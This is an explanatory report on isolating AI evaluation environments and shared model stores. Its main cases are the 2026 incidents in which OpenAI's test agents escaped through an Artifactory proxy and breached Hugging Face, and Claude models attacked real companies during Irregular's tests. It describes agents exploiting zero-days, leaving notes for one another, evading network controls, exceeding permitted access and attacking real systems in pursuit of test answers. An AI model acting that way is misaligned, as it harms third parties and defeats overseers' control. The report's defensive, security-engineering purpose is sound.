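# Isolating AI evaluation environments and shared model stores to prevent breaches between organisations

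## What do AI organisations share, and how can a breach travel through it?

Companies and institutes that develop AI models test them before and after release. In many of these tests, the model works as an agent, using a computer to read files, write and run programs, and install software over many steps without a person directing each one. Testers run the agent in an evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, network and supporting services used for the test. They usually restrict the environment's connections to the outside because nobody can be sure beforehand what the agent will do.

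Few evaluation environments are self-contained, though. They get software through an internal service that downloads it from the internet, models and datasets from public platforms, and often computing power from a cloud company with many other customers. Each of these services has other users, so it is a possible route from one organisation into another. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes how models the company was testing got out through one such service and broke into production systems (those that serve real users) at Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing models and datasets.

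### What a test needs, and who supplies it

The agent's own code runs in a sandbox, a restricted computer meant to keep that code away from everything else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual restrictions: a limited view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity and grant access) unless somebody explicitly grants them. The sandbox gives complete protection only if it checks every relevant effect of the code, so a single unfiltered channel or a helper tool running outside the sandbox leaves the protection incomplete.

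An evaluation can involve machines other than the sandbox. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. For each task, the agent receives the source code, the build scripts and an input that triggers the flaw. It attacks a separate target machine, which a controller server resets on request.

Agents also need packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that developers publish in public registries. Any sizeable program depends on them, so an agent that cannot install them cannot build or test much. The agents at OpenAI had a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. The company intended some workloads to run without internet access and gave others limited browsing or package access.

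Some tests that look self-contained use the network. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on programming tasks in sandboxes without direct internet access, but could not grade nine of the 500 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified there. The checks for those tasks post data to outside websites or fetch live pages, so they time out offline whatever the agent submits. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the team blocked the network while the agent worked but let the grading stage fetch dependencies through a proxy.

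Full internet access would solve that problem but ruin the measurement, because the answers to many test tasks are online. When Liu and colleagues opened the network and left each project's later version history in place, the pass rate over 60 trials rose from 50% to 65%. Nineteen of the 39 successes relied on a shortcut, and in seven runs the agent fetched source code from outside.

The common compromise is a package proxy, an internal service that fetches packages from the internet for machines without internet access and keeps copies. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory in this role. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* explains that the proxy's cache starts empty, and that when a client asks for a package, the proxy fetches it from the public registry and stores it. The next client gets the stored copy, according to JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work*. A mirror would hold its copies in advance,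 whereas a proxy fetches them on request and is therefore designed to connect to the internet. To remove that connection, an administrator has to switch the repository to an offline setting, in which it serves only what it already holds.

Artifacts are stored files that other systems load or run. They include packages, datasets, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and container images (bundles from which a computer starts a ready-configured program). An artifact store holds these files and supplies them on request. Companies keep unpublished models and software there, and their production systems load files from it.

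The artifact store and the package proxy can be a single service, even if a diagram shows them as two. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* advertises Artifactory as a place to manage a company's proprietary models alongside copies from the public Hugging Face Hub, and Google Cloud offers "virtual" repositories that put private packages and proxied public ones behind a single access point. This is convenient for developers, but it means that an agent with permission to install a public package may be connecting to the server that holds the company's private models.

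A model hub does the same job in public, where many organisations publish their models and datasets and download those of others. Hugging Face describes its aim as building the largest open-source collection of models, datasets and demonstrations, and competitors publish in the same collection. Baidu released nothing there in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit research institute, announced in August that its storage on the Hugging Face Hub was roughly tripling to nearly two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Hugging Face's own servers also open uploaded datasets to show excerpts from them.

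Finally, many teams rent the computers they use. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate a desktop, runs the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes, both hosted on the cloud platform Modal. Customers whose work runs on the same platform are called tenants, and each of Modal's tenants relies on Modal to keep the others out.

### The parts as a graph

Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, an essay on company networks, argues that the system inventories most companies keep are misleading, because an attacker who gets into one machine moves through its connections to others, looking for a path to something valuable. The same reasoning applies to evaluation environments.

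A diagram can show each system as a point and the connections between systems as two kinds of arrow. A request arrow from X to Y means that X can send a request to Y. A file arrow from X to Y means that X will run files from Y, or will open them in a program that could run code hidden inside. An attacker who controls X can act on Y along a request arrow. A file arrow carries danger the other way, from Y to X. For example, if a production server runs files from a store, whoever controls the store's contents controls the server. Y is therefore reachable from X if a chain of steps leads from X to Y, where each step follows a request arrow forwards or a file arrow backwards.

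| From | To | Kind of arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package proxy | Request and file | The agent installs packages |
| Package proxy | Public registries and hubs | Request | The proxy fetches what it does not yet hold |
| Evaluation environment | Model hub | Request and file | Tests load models and datasets |
| Production systems | Artifact store | Request and file | The company deploys its own models and software |
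| Model hub's servers | Hub users | File | The servers open uploaded datasets |
| Cloud platform | Tenants | File | Running their code is the platform's business |

In a simple case, a sandbox can send requests to the internet and to a package proxy, and the proxy can also send requests to the internet. A ban on direct egress (network traffic leaving the environment) removes the sandbox's own connection to the internet, but an agent in the sandbox can still reach the internet through the proxy. This is a transitive path, a route to a forbidden system through a permitted one. To close it, the testers must also block the sandbox's requests to the proxy, which leaves the agent without packages, or the proxy's requests to the internet, which leaves the agent with only the packages that somebody stored beforehand.

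Current test set-ups block direct connections to the outside but keep indirect ones. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to turn software patches into attacks, the containers with the agent's tools connect to the target over one network and to a proxy over another, and only the proxy connects to the outside. Liu and colleagues block direct outbound traffic from their sandboxes but leave them a package proxy and a tunnel back to the training system.

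Neither design is careless, because real connections can be restricted. A proxy that forwards requests only to approved registries limits the sandbox to those registries. Removing the sandbox's direct connection then helps somewhat, since all traffic must pass through a single point where the testers can filter and record it. But this protects the sandbox only as long as the filter works. Liu and colleagues warn that "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment," because the model can change the settings that direct the sandbox's traffic to the proxy. The network itself therefore has to block traffic that bypasses the proxy.

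The proxy's restrictions are also software. JFrog lets administrators define which files users may request from a repository, but these patterns do not apply to administrator accounts, so an attacker who becomes an administrator can bypass them. A zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it, can turn access to a few registries into access to everything. OpenAI concluded after its incident that denying workloads direct internet access had "proved insufficient", because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links could all provide indirect paths.

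How many arrows to draw is a matter of judgement. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes an access graph by Ammann and colleagues in which an arrow joins two machines only if a suitable connection exists, the destination has an exploitable vulnerability and the source meets the exploit's requirements. In practice a defender can enter only known vulnerabilities, so such a graph omits zero-days like those that agents found in OpenAI's Artifactory. For tests of capable models it seems safer to draw an arrow wherever a connection exists. The drawback is that nearly everything then reaches nearly everything, so the graph gives little help in deciding what to fix first.

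The graph also shows how a breach can cross between organisations that have no network link. Suppose company A's evaluation environment can send requests to a model hub, directly or through a proxy, and company B's production systems run files from the same hub. An attacker who escapes A's sandbox and gains the right to change a file that B uses has a path into B, which runs forwards to the hub and then backwards along B's file arrow. Microsoft's rule is that everything a valuable asset depends on needs protection as thorough as the asset's own. B can hardly follow that rule, because it has no control over A's sandboxes and little over the hub.

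### Five kinds of path

The arrows mark where a breach could go. Five mechanisms can carry it there, and they differ in which boundary fails.

Server-side request forgery lets an attacker use a server as a relay. MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that receives a web address and fetches what is there without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. To any firewall on the way, the request appears to come from the server, not the attacker. A broader entry, MITRE's *CWE-441*, names three conditions that together make forwarding a vulnerability: the intermediary has different access from the requester, something prevents the requester from contacting the target directly, and the requester can create a request that the intermediary was not meant to forward for it. A package proxy for sandboxes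 meets the first two by design, so avoiding this vulnerability depends on preventing the third.

MITRE marks this weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning technology. One of its examples is a toolkit for language models that fetched images from any address it received. Attackers used it in April 2026 to scan for open ports. MITRE rates lists of forbidden destinations as only moderately effective. A better control is a firewall outside the service that allows only a short list of destinations, provided none of them can relay requests elsewhere.

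An artifact can spread a breach if opening it runs code. Some model formats allow files to contain code that runs when they are loaded, and packages may include installation scripts. The attacker needs no open connection to the victim, because the file can sit in a store for weeks until a system with more access loads it. Using formats that hold only data removes most of the danger. Opening unfamiliar files in a sandbox without credentials or network access contains much of the rest.

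Anyone who can write to a shared store can pass content to everyone who reads from it. If evaluation runs can write to the store production loads its models from, network rules between the two will not isolate them. A cache can also connect parties, even if they cannot upload to it directly. JFrog's product does not let users upload into the cache of a remote repository, but one client's request determines what the proxy fetches and later clients receive. A flaw in how the proxy files its copies could therefore put one party's content under a name that others rely on. Shared write access also lets separate runs communicate, and OpenAI's agents used it to leave one another notes. Separate stores, or read-only access for the less trusted party, would restore the boundary. Readers can also check each file against a trusted content digest, a short value computed from the file's bytes, to see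 whether it has changed.

Credentials can create paths between systems that a network diagram does not show. Microsoft gives the example of a user who has the same password in two domains that do not trust each other, which creates a "hidden edge" between them. A key that its owner has published by accident is worse, because it gives access to the owner's account from any machine that can reach the service. Proxies also hold credentials of their own. JFrog's product can store a password or token for each outside repository it fetches from, so whoever takes over the proxy may gain access that no sandbox ever had. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so the credential was of little use in telling one run from another. A thief would gain much less from keys that are each limited to a single run, grant few permissions and expire soon.

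Weak separation between tenants is a fault of the platform. When two customers' programs run on the same infrastructure, one can get at the other's files, memory or keys through a flaw in the layer between them or through an internal service that both can reach. An ordinary break-in at a customer can look similar from outside. During the July incident, an agent took over an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to unauthenticated requests, but Modal confirmed to OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". In a true tenant breach, the victim may have configured everything correctly, so prevention falls to the platform's operator, who can, for instance, give each tenant a separate virtual machine.

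An intruder may use several of these mechanisms in a row. For example, they can use a leaked key to get into an account on a hub and publish a harmful file from it. That file can then run on a server that the key alone does not give access to.

### One shared proxy or a thousand: an illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer makes 1,000 evaluation runs, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of compromising the package proxy it uses. A run is exposed if any run, including itself, compromises its proxy.

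If each of 1,000 runs independently has a 0.001 probability of breaching its proxy, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the runs share one proxy, a single breach exposes every run, so either all 1,000 are exposed or none are, and the expected number is about 632. If each run has its own proxy, a breach exposes only that run, and the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If g runs share each proxy, the expected number is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999ᵍ).

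| Runs per proxy | Number of proxies | Chance that a given proxy falls | Expected exposed runs | Chance that at least one proxy falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% | 95 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 632 | 63% |

Separate proxies limit how much a first breach exposes but, on these assumptions, do not make one less likely, so the last column is the same in every row. Expected exposure grows almost in proportion to the number of runs sharing a proxy, up to about 100 runs.

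The calculation uses the same 0.1% for every run, though the figure is probably different for a spreadsheet task and a hacking task. It also counts runs that had already finished when the proxy was breached. If the runs go one after another, and only the first successful run and those after it count, the expected number for the shared proxy drops from 632 to about 368. The thousand proxies also have to be truly separate, because if one administrator's password opens all of them, they amount to a single proxy.

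The least realistic assumption is that the runs are independent. Agents in different runs at OpenAI passed findings to one another through Artifactory, and a run that starts with its predecessors' notes has a better chance of succeeding than they had. With a shared proxy, this raises the 63%. With separate proxies, it could raise the figure of 1, because a thousand copies of the same product have the same flaws, and a method that works on one will probably work on the rest once other runs learn of it. Separate proxies remove the place where OpenAI's agents left their notes, but runs could still pass notes through anything else that several of them can write to, such as a web cache or a hub account.

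## What happened between OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026?

Between July 8 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their evaluation environment through its package proxy, took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and no person directed them. Agents had already escaped through the same proxy in May and June. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, but agents escaped again about a day after testing resumed.

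### The test and the boundaries around it

The test was ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. To pass a task, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, from it. OpenAI ran the benchmark on its own infrastructure. The benchmark's makers had no part in deploying or operating it there, according to a timeline that Hugging Face published in late July, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

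The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is one of OpenAI's commercial models, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. It is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and work with other agents. OpenAI ran both models without the classifiers that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

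Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied its technical report in August, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. Working for a long time on an impossible task gives an agent more opportunity to look for a way around it, so a benchmark with such tasks puts more strain on an evaluation environment than its subject alone would suggest.

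OpenAI gave each run its own container and did not intend agents in separate runs to communicate. The containers for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection. They got packages from JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself and which had internet access. Artifactory therefore had to keep the runs apart, keep them off the internet, and keep ordinary users from acting as administrators, and by the end of June it had failed at all three.

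### From stray files to administrator control

Agents first broke the separation between runs, and they did so without hacking. The earliest file that OpenAI found agents writing to Artifactory dates from April 20. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive documents that it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file there. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database file wrote a note asking whether any other agent had it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board.

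They could do this because OpenAI had given many runs a credential with write access to Artifactory. Installing a package does not require uploading one, so read-only access would have closed this channel.

On May 26, agents reached the internet through server-side request forgery, which they got working partly with the help of notes from other runs. This let them make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses for them. A firewall that allowed Artifactory to connect only to the package registries would have stopped most such requests, even with the flaw still in the software. On June 12, the agents used the same technique to make Artifactory send a request to one of its own internal interfaces.

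On May 26, six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, agents in an unrelated workload got out by a different route, using Hugging Face to reach the internet. Their environment included a service that fetched web pages under central rules. Through this service, they used Hugging Face tokens that other people had publicly exposed and set up a small relay on Spaces, Hugging Face's application hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July intrusion.

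On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. Artifactory issues access tokens to its users and renews them on request, but an old part of the software did not properly check the tokens it was renewing. It accepted a forged token and returned a genuine administrator token. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. No patch existed because nobody had known of the flaw. But a sandbox that only installs packages doesn't need to contact the part of Artifactory that renews tokens. OpenAI could have prevented the agents from reaching the flaw by putting a filter in front of the server that allowed only package downloads.

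OpenAI's staff noticed some of this as it happened. On June 27 an alert led them to the ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue. The agents overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on July 4. The next day responders found the unauthorised administrator, repositories and plugins, and took the server offline.

A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request they could make. It reported the token flaw to JFrog the same day. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

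These repairs addressed the flaws that OpenAI knew about, and the rebuild also erased the message board. The layout did not change, so sandboxes could still send requests to a server connected to the internet, with only that server's software between them and the internet. According to OpenAI, the people who handled the outage had not grasped how much the agents were communicating, so they treated the failure as a break-in on a single server. They probably thought repairing that server was enough.

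### Out through the proxy again

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet. Agents had found another unknown vulnerability in Artifactory and were again using the server as a relay. Later that day they set up a new message board on it. They did not need a credential this time, because the rebuilt server still let anonymous visitors create directories.

On July 9, an agent broke out of its sandbox and gained root access (complete control) on the virtual machine underneath. A second agent independently did the same, then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent controlled the whole machine. The agent then got out through the Artifactory proxy, a route that would have been available even to an agent that had never left its sandbox.

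After getting out through Artifactory, the agents could still send only requests that the proxy would relay. They found a less restricted route on Modal, where one agent, searching for ExploitGym solutions, came across an application that a customer had left open to anyone. The application ran CyberGym, a related benchmark, and executed code that visitors submitted. By 08:30 UTC on July 9 an agent was running commands in the customer's container, and by that evening agents had a lasting root connection. A login requirement would have kept the agents out, and limits on the container's outbound traffic would have made it much less useful to them once they were in.

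The agents now had a computer with its own internet connection, outside OpenAI's network and controls. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face calls this computer a "launchpad" from which the agent staged the rest of the campaign. The agents also used a leaked password to store files in an account on another platform, which OpenAI does not name.

### Into Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's clusters by uploading a dataset, as any user might, and on July 10 they had found 14 working user credentials with permission to do that. The container on Modal had no private connection to the clusters.

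Hugging Face's production systems include machines, called workers, that open uploaded datasets to show excerpts. On the morning of July 11, agents uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its own local files instead of an excerpt. Those files included credentials for other production services. At 16:07 UTC, a second kind of dataset made a worker run a command that an agent had written.

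In the graph described earlier, the agents went forwards along a request arrow to the hub, then backwards along a file arrow into the servers that read from it. A firewall between the internet and the workers would have made little difference, because the workers fetched the dangerous file themselves as part of their normal job. Opening each upload in a sandbox with no credentials and no network access would have contained both attacks. The first dataset would have had no secrets to return, and commands from the second could not have reached other machines.

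The workers could reach the public hub and write to it. The agents passed commands to the workers and collected the results through a dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, so they never had to connect to the workers directly.

The agents next had to get from a single worker to the rest of the company's systems. Hugging Face runs its programs with Kubernetes, which manages groups of machines called clusters. On the evening of July 11, the agents used a worker's service credentials to gain root access to the machine it ran on. Around midnight, they read a key belonging to the tool that controls access to the clusters. The key gave them a list of about 54 destinations and let them view one cluster as an administrator could, but not change anything in it. Early on July 12, they started a container in another cluster, with access to the files on its host machine. OpenAI calculates that this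 was less than 13 hours after the first command on a worker.

In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's list of the weaknesses: "unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access, and long-lived credentials". Hugging Face believes a capable human attacker could have found them all. The agents differed from a human attacker in how much they tried. Most of their actions led nowhere, but they switched to another route whenever one closed and went back to old leads.

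Hugging Face also protected its source code by making it accessible only from its virtual private network (VPN). The agents had taken a VPN key from the clusters, and late on July 12 they used it to enrol the Modal container in the VPN as if it were one of Hugging Face's own machines. They downloaded four private code repositories within about two hours. A VPN that admitted only registered devices would have rejected the container even though the key was genuine.

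On July 12 the agents also forged an access token with signing material from Hugging Face's production systems and used it to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, the sort of file they were looking for, from a user's account. They first copied it to the container on Modal. That evening they used Artifactory as a relay to bring it into OpenAI's evaluation environment, so the proxy failed as a boundary in both directions.

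None of this improved the agents' scores. According to OpenAI, most agents had already worked out the right flag for their task from ExploitGym's public code. They carried on because they had read in the benchmark's paper that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

### How far it went, and who established what

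Neither company could see the whole path. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent through dataset processing into several internal clusters, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20. It then had the agents' own records to work from, and several of the most specific figures about Hugging Face's systems come from OpenAI:

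- agents ran code on 41 production workers,
- they gained root access on at least one production machine,
- and they took credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, using its platform's logs and logs it recovered from the container on Modal while fighting the intrusion. It relied on OpenAI's account for the escape from OpenAI's sandbox.

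A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks that figure down by day. It shows 7,677 actions on July 11 alone and about 4,900 over July 9 and 10, before any Hugging Face worker had disclosed anything, so more than a quarter of the total was preparation elsewhere. But the count covers only actions that Hugging Face could recover, and it leaves out the two months in which agents had been working on Artifactory.

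Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 7 and July 13, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face says the agents read customer content in five datasets. Its wording seems to have changed: the version skybrian quotes says these datasets held the ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions, while the version Schneier quotes says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to those benchmarks. The second version is more cautious and probably more reliable, since a company can more easily list the files somebody opened than say what they were for. Hugging Face also says the only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries.

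OpenAI's additional details make the customer data look slightly more affected. One GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where others could have seen them. Both source datasets may be among the five. Agents also encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and put it in a public dataset in pieces.

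Hugging Face, from which many organisations download models, found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked that its container images and published packages were clean. The agents came closest to changing released software on July 13, when they altered a private code repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and triggered the associated automated build. The proposal was closed, and the change never reached a release. If it had, the breach could have spread to users of Hugging Face's software.

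OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products ran. Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI found no harm to the unnamed storage platform beyond the one user's account. JFrog's cloud service was not involved, because OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory.

The breach of OpenAI's research systems was more serious. An agent poisoned Artifactory's cache of container images, but OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran the substitute. On July 13, agents stole the key that the rebuilt Artifactory used to sign tokens, and made themselves administrators again. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found that key among files that earlier runs had left in the cache. By the end of the day, agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security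 monitoring. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the path to Hugging Face, though an alert about them led it to discover that path. It later removed Artifactory from the environment.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21, one day after it linked its agents to the intrusion, and updated it on July 28 and 29. The August report differs from that account in several places.

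| Point | July account | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the events | The ExploitGym test in July | Training runs in the spring, with internet access by May 26 |
| Flaws in the proxy | One zero-day; the July 28 update mentioned others | Several, exploited between May and July |
| Route to the internet | Through the proxy's flaw, then from machine to machine until one had internet access | Through Artifactory's own internet connection |
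| Main model | A "pre-release model"; from July 28, a research prototype never meant for release | The same prototype, responsible for most of the activity |
| What the agents obtained | Test solutions from Hugging Face's production database | Private CyberGym files and selected rows of private datasets |

The change in the route matters most to people designing evaluation environments. In the July account, the agents had to cross a series of internal machines after compromising the proxy, so better barriers inside the research network might have stopped them. In the August account, they had no internal machines left to cross after that point. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to if the machine with internet access in the July text was Artifactory's own server, but OpenAI did not describe it that way at the time.

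In July, OpenAI said its models had needed great effort to defeat a "highly isolated environment". It later said that agents had been getting through that environment's proxy since May, and that one of its teams had seen them do it. Because the July escape was the second from a layout that had already failed, it is weaker evidence of how well a sound design resists capable models than OpenAI first implied.

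### JFrog's patches

JFrog's statement *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (July 27, 2026) confirmed that OpenAI's models had found zero-day vulnerabilities in self-hosted copies of Artifactory. JFrog released fixes for all customers. Companies running their own copies had to upgrade, but cloud customers didn't need to do anything.

In August, JFrog added that OpenAI's system had been fully patched within two days of the first incident, but did not say which incident it meant. If it meant the outage, agents escaped from the fully patched system on July 8. Fast patching helps, but it can only remove reported flaws, and these agents were finding new ones.

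The number of vulnerabilities depends on what one counts. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight credited to OpenAI's staff in the notes for a single Artifactory release. JFrog's advisory lists 13 for July 27, eight rated high severity and five medium, and another 25 for August 12. JFrog does not mark which ones the agents used, but some can be matched by their descriptions. One July entry, a failure to check token signatures that gives ordinary users an administrator token, fits what happened on June 26. OpenAI identifies the flaw behind the poisoned image cache as one of the August entries.

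Four of the 13 July entries concern flaws that could make Artifactory send requests to unintended destinations, and JFrog rates all four as medium. In an evaluation environment that relies on the proxy to keep agents off the internet, one such flaw is enough for an agent to escape. The medium rating may be fair for an ordinary company, where the flaw is one step towards something worse, but testers who patch in order of JFrog's severity ratings would fix these flaws late.

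JFrog published 43 Artifactory vulnerabilities between July 27 and August 28, including a few later entries. Its list has 20 for the previous four and a half years. The product is unlikely to have become so much worse in a month, so the increase is probably because people and models had begun searching it harder for flaws. Other package proxies may well have as many flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

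The last of the 43 flaws, from August 28, is rated critical. In Artifactory's default configuration, it could allow an attacker without an account to become an administrator. In its *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), Canada's Cyber Centre noted reports in September that attackers were already exploiting it. This flaw is not among those OpenAI describes, but a company that had installed the July fixes but no later ones was still vulnerable. An attacker needs only a network connection to the server, which every sandbox that installs packages through Artifactory has.

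## What other intrusions have begun in evaluation environments?

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check whether its own models had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems, at three organisations in total. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, operated the environments used in all six runs.

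Within a week, OpenAI and Meta confirmed that their models had also attacked real targets during Irregular's tests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case from its own testing. None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox, because each already had a working internet connection.

### Anthropic's first three incidents

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look. The agent actually had internet access, which Anthropic says neither company knew. The models ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

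The most damaging intrusion began after Irregular gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

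Claude Mythos 5 reached its victim through a shared service. A document in the simulated environment told new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. The model did not stop either. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated.

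The attack took a similar path to the one into Hugging Face, but through PyPI instead of the hub. The security company had no link to the test, and the model had no information that the company existed. Read-only access to PyPI would have blocked the attack, which required an upload. If the scanner at the other end had held no credentials, the attack could not have exposed any.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet. It got into one company's public web application through basic weaknesses, including a debugging page that displayed credentials. It later stopped after finding that the application's cloud account was unrelated to the exercise and concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of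 the reruns, so the original stop, which Anthropic had at first found somewhat encouraging, may have been luck.

### The incident that the first review missed

In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, when it noticed a set of runs that its July review had left out. One of them contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, three months before the earliest that Anthropic had reported. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has published little else about this case but does not consider it worse than the others. Even so, giving agents a working way to abandon a task seems a sensible precaution.

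The July review had missed these runs because Anthropic, wanting to disclose quickly, relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The search covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, which was a poor criterion because the underlying fault was that nobody knew which runs had access.

The second search began with about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

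Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now says that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In a replica of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Better training evidently helps, but models that still act this way so often can't replace isolation. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

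### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, deals mainly with the match between an invented name and a real domain. The company normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but the check missed this domain, which was not widely known. The agent's instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

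The post gives little explanation of why the internet was open. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected this the same day. Anthropic blames a "misconfiguration" in one place and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in another. A misconfiguration means that somebody set a control wrongly, whereas in a misunderstanding each side may have done exactly what it meant to, because the two had different ideas of what the setting should be. There was probably some of both, since Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

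Irregular also traces the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The matching name explains only one of those incidents.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised Irregular's explanation of why the target's name matched a real domain. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he points out that the post variously attributes the match to human oversight, the domain's obscurity, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is designed. Irregular's proposal to recheck names before each run would directly address only the last of these. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".test", so that nobody can register them, and a target using one could not have matched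 a real website. The match would also have done no harm if the network had been closed.

### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had been affected too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that a model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials to operate the site. As in Anthropic's runs, the instructions had said there was no internet access.

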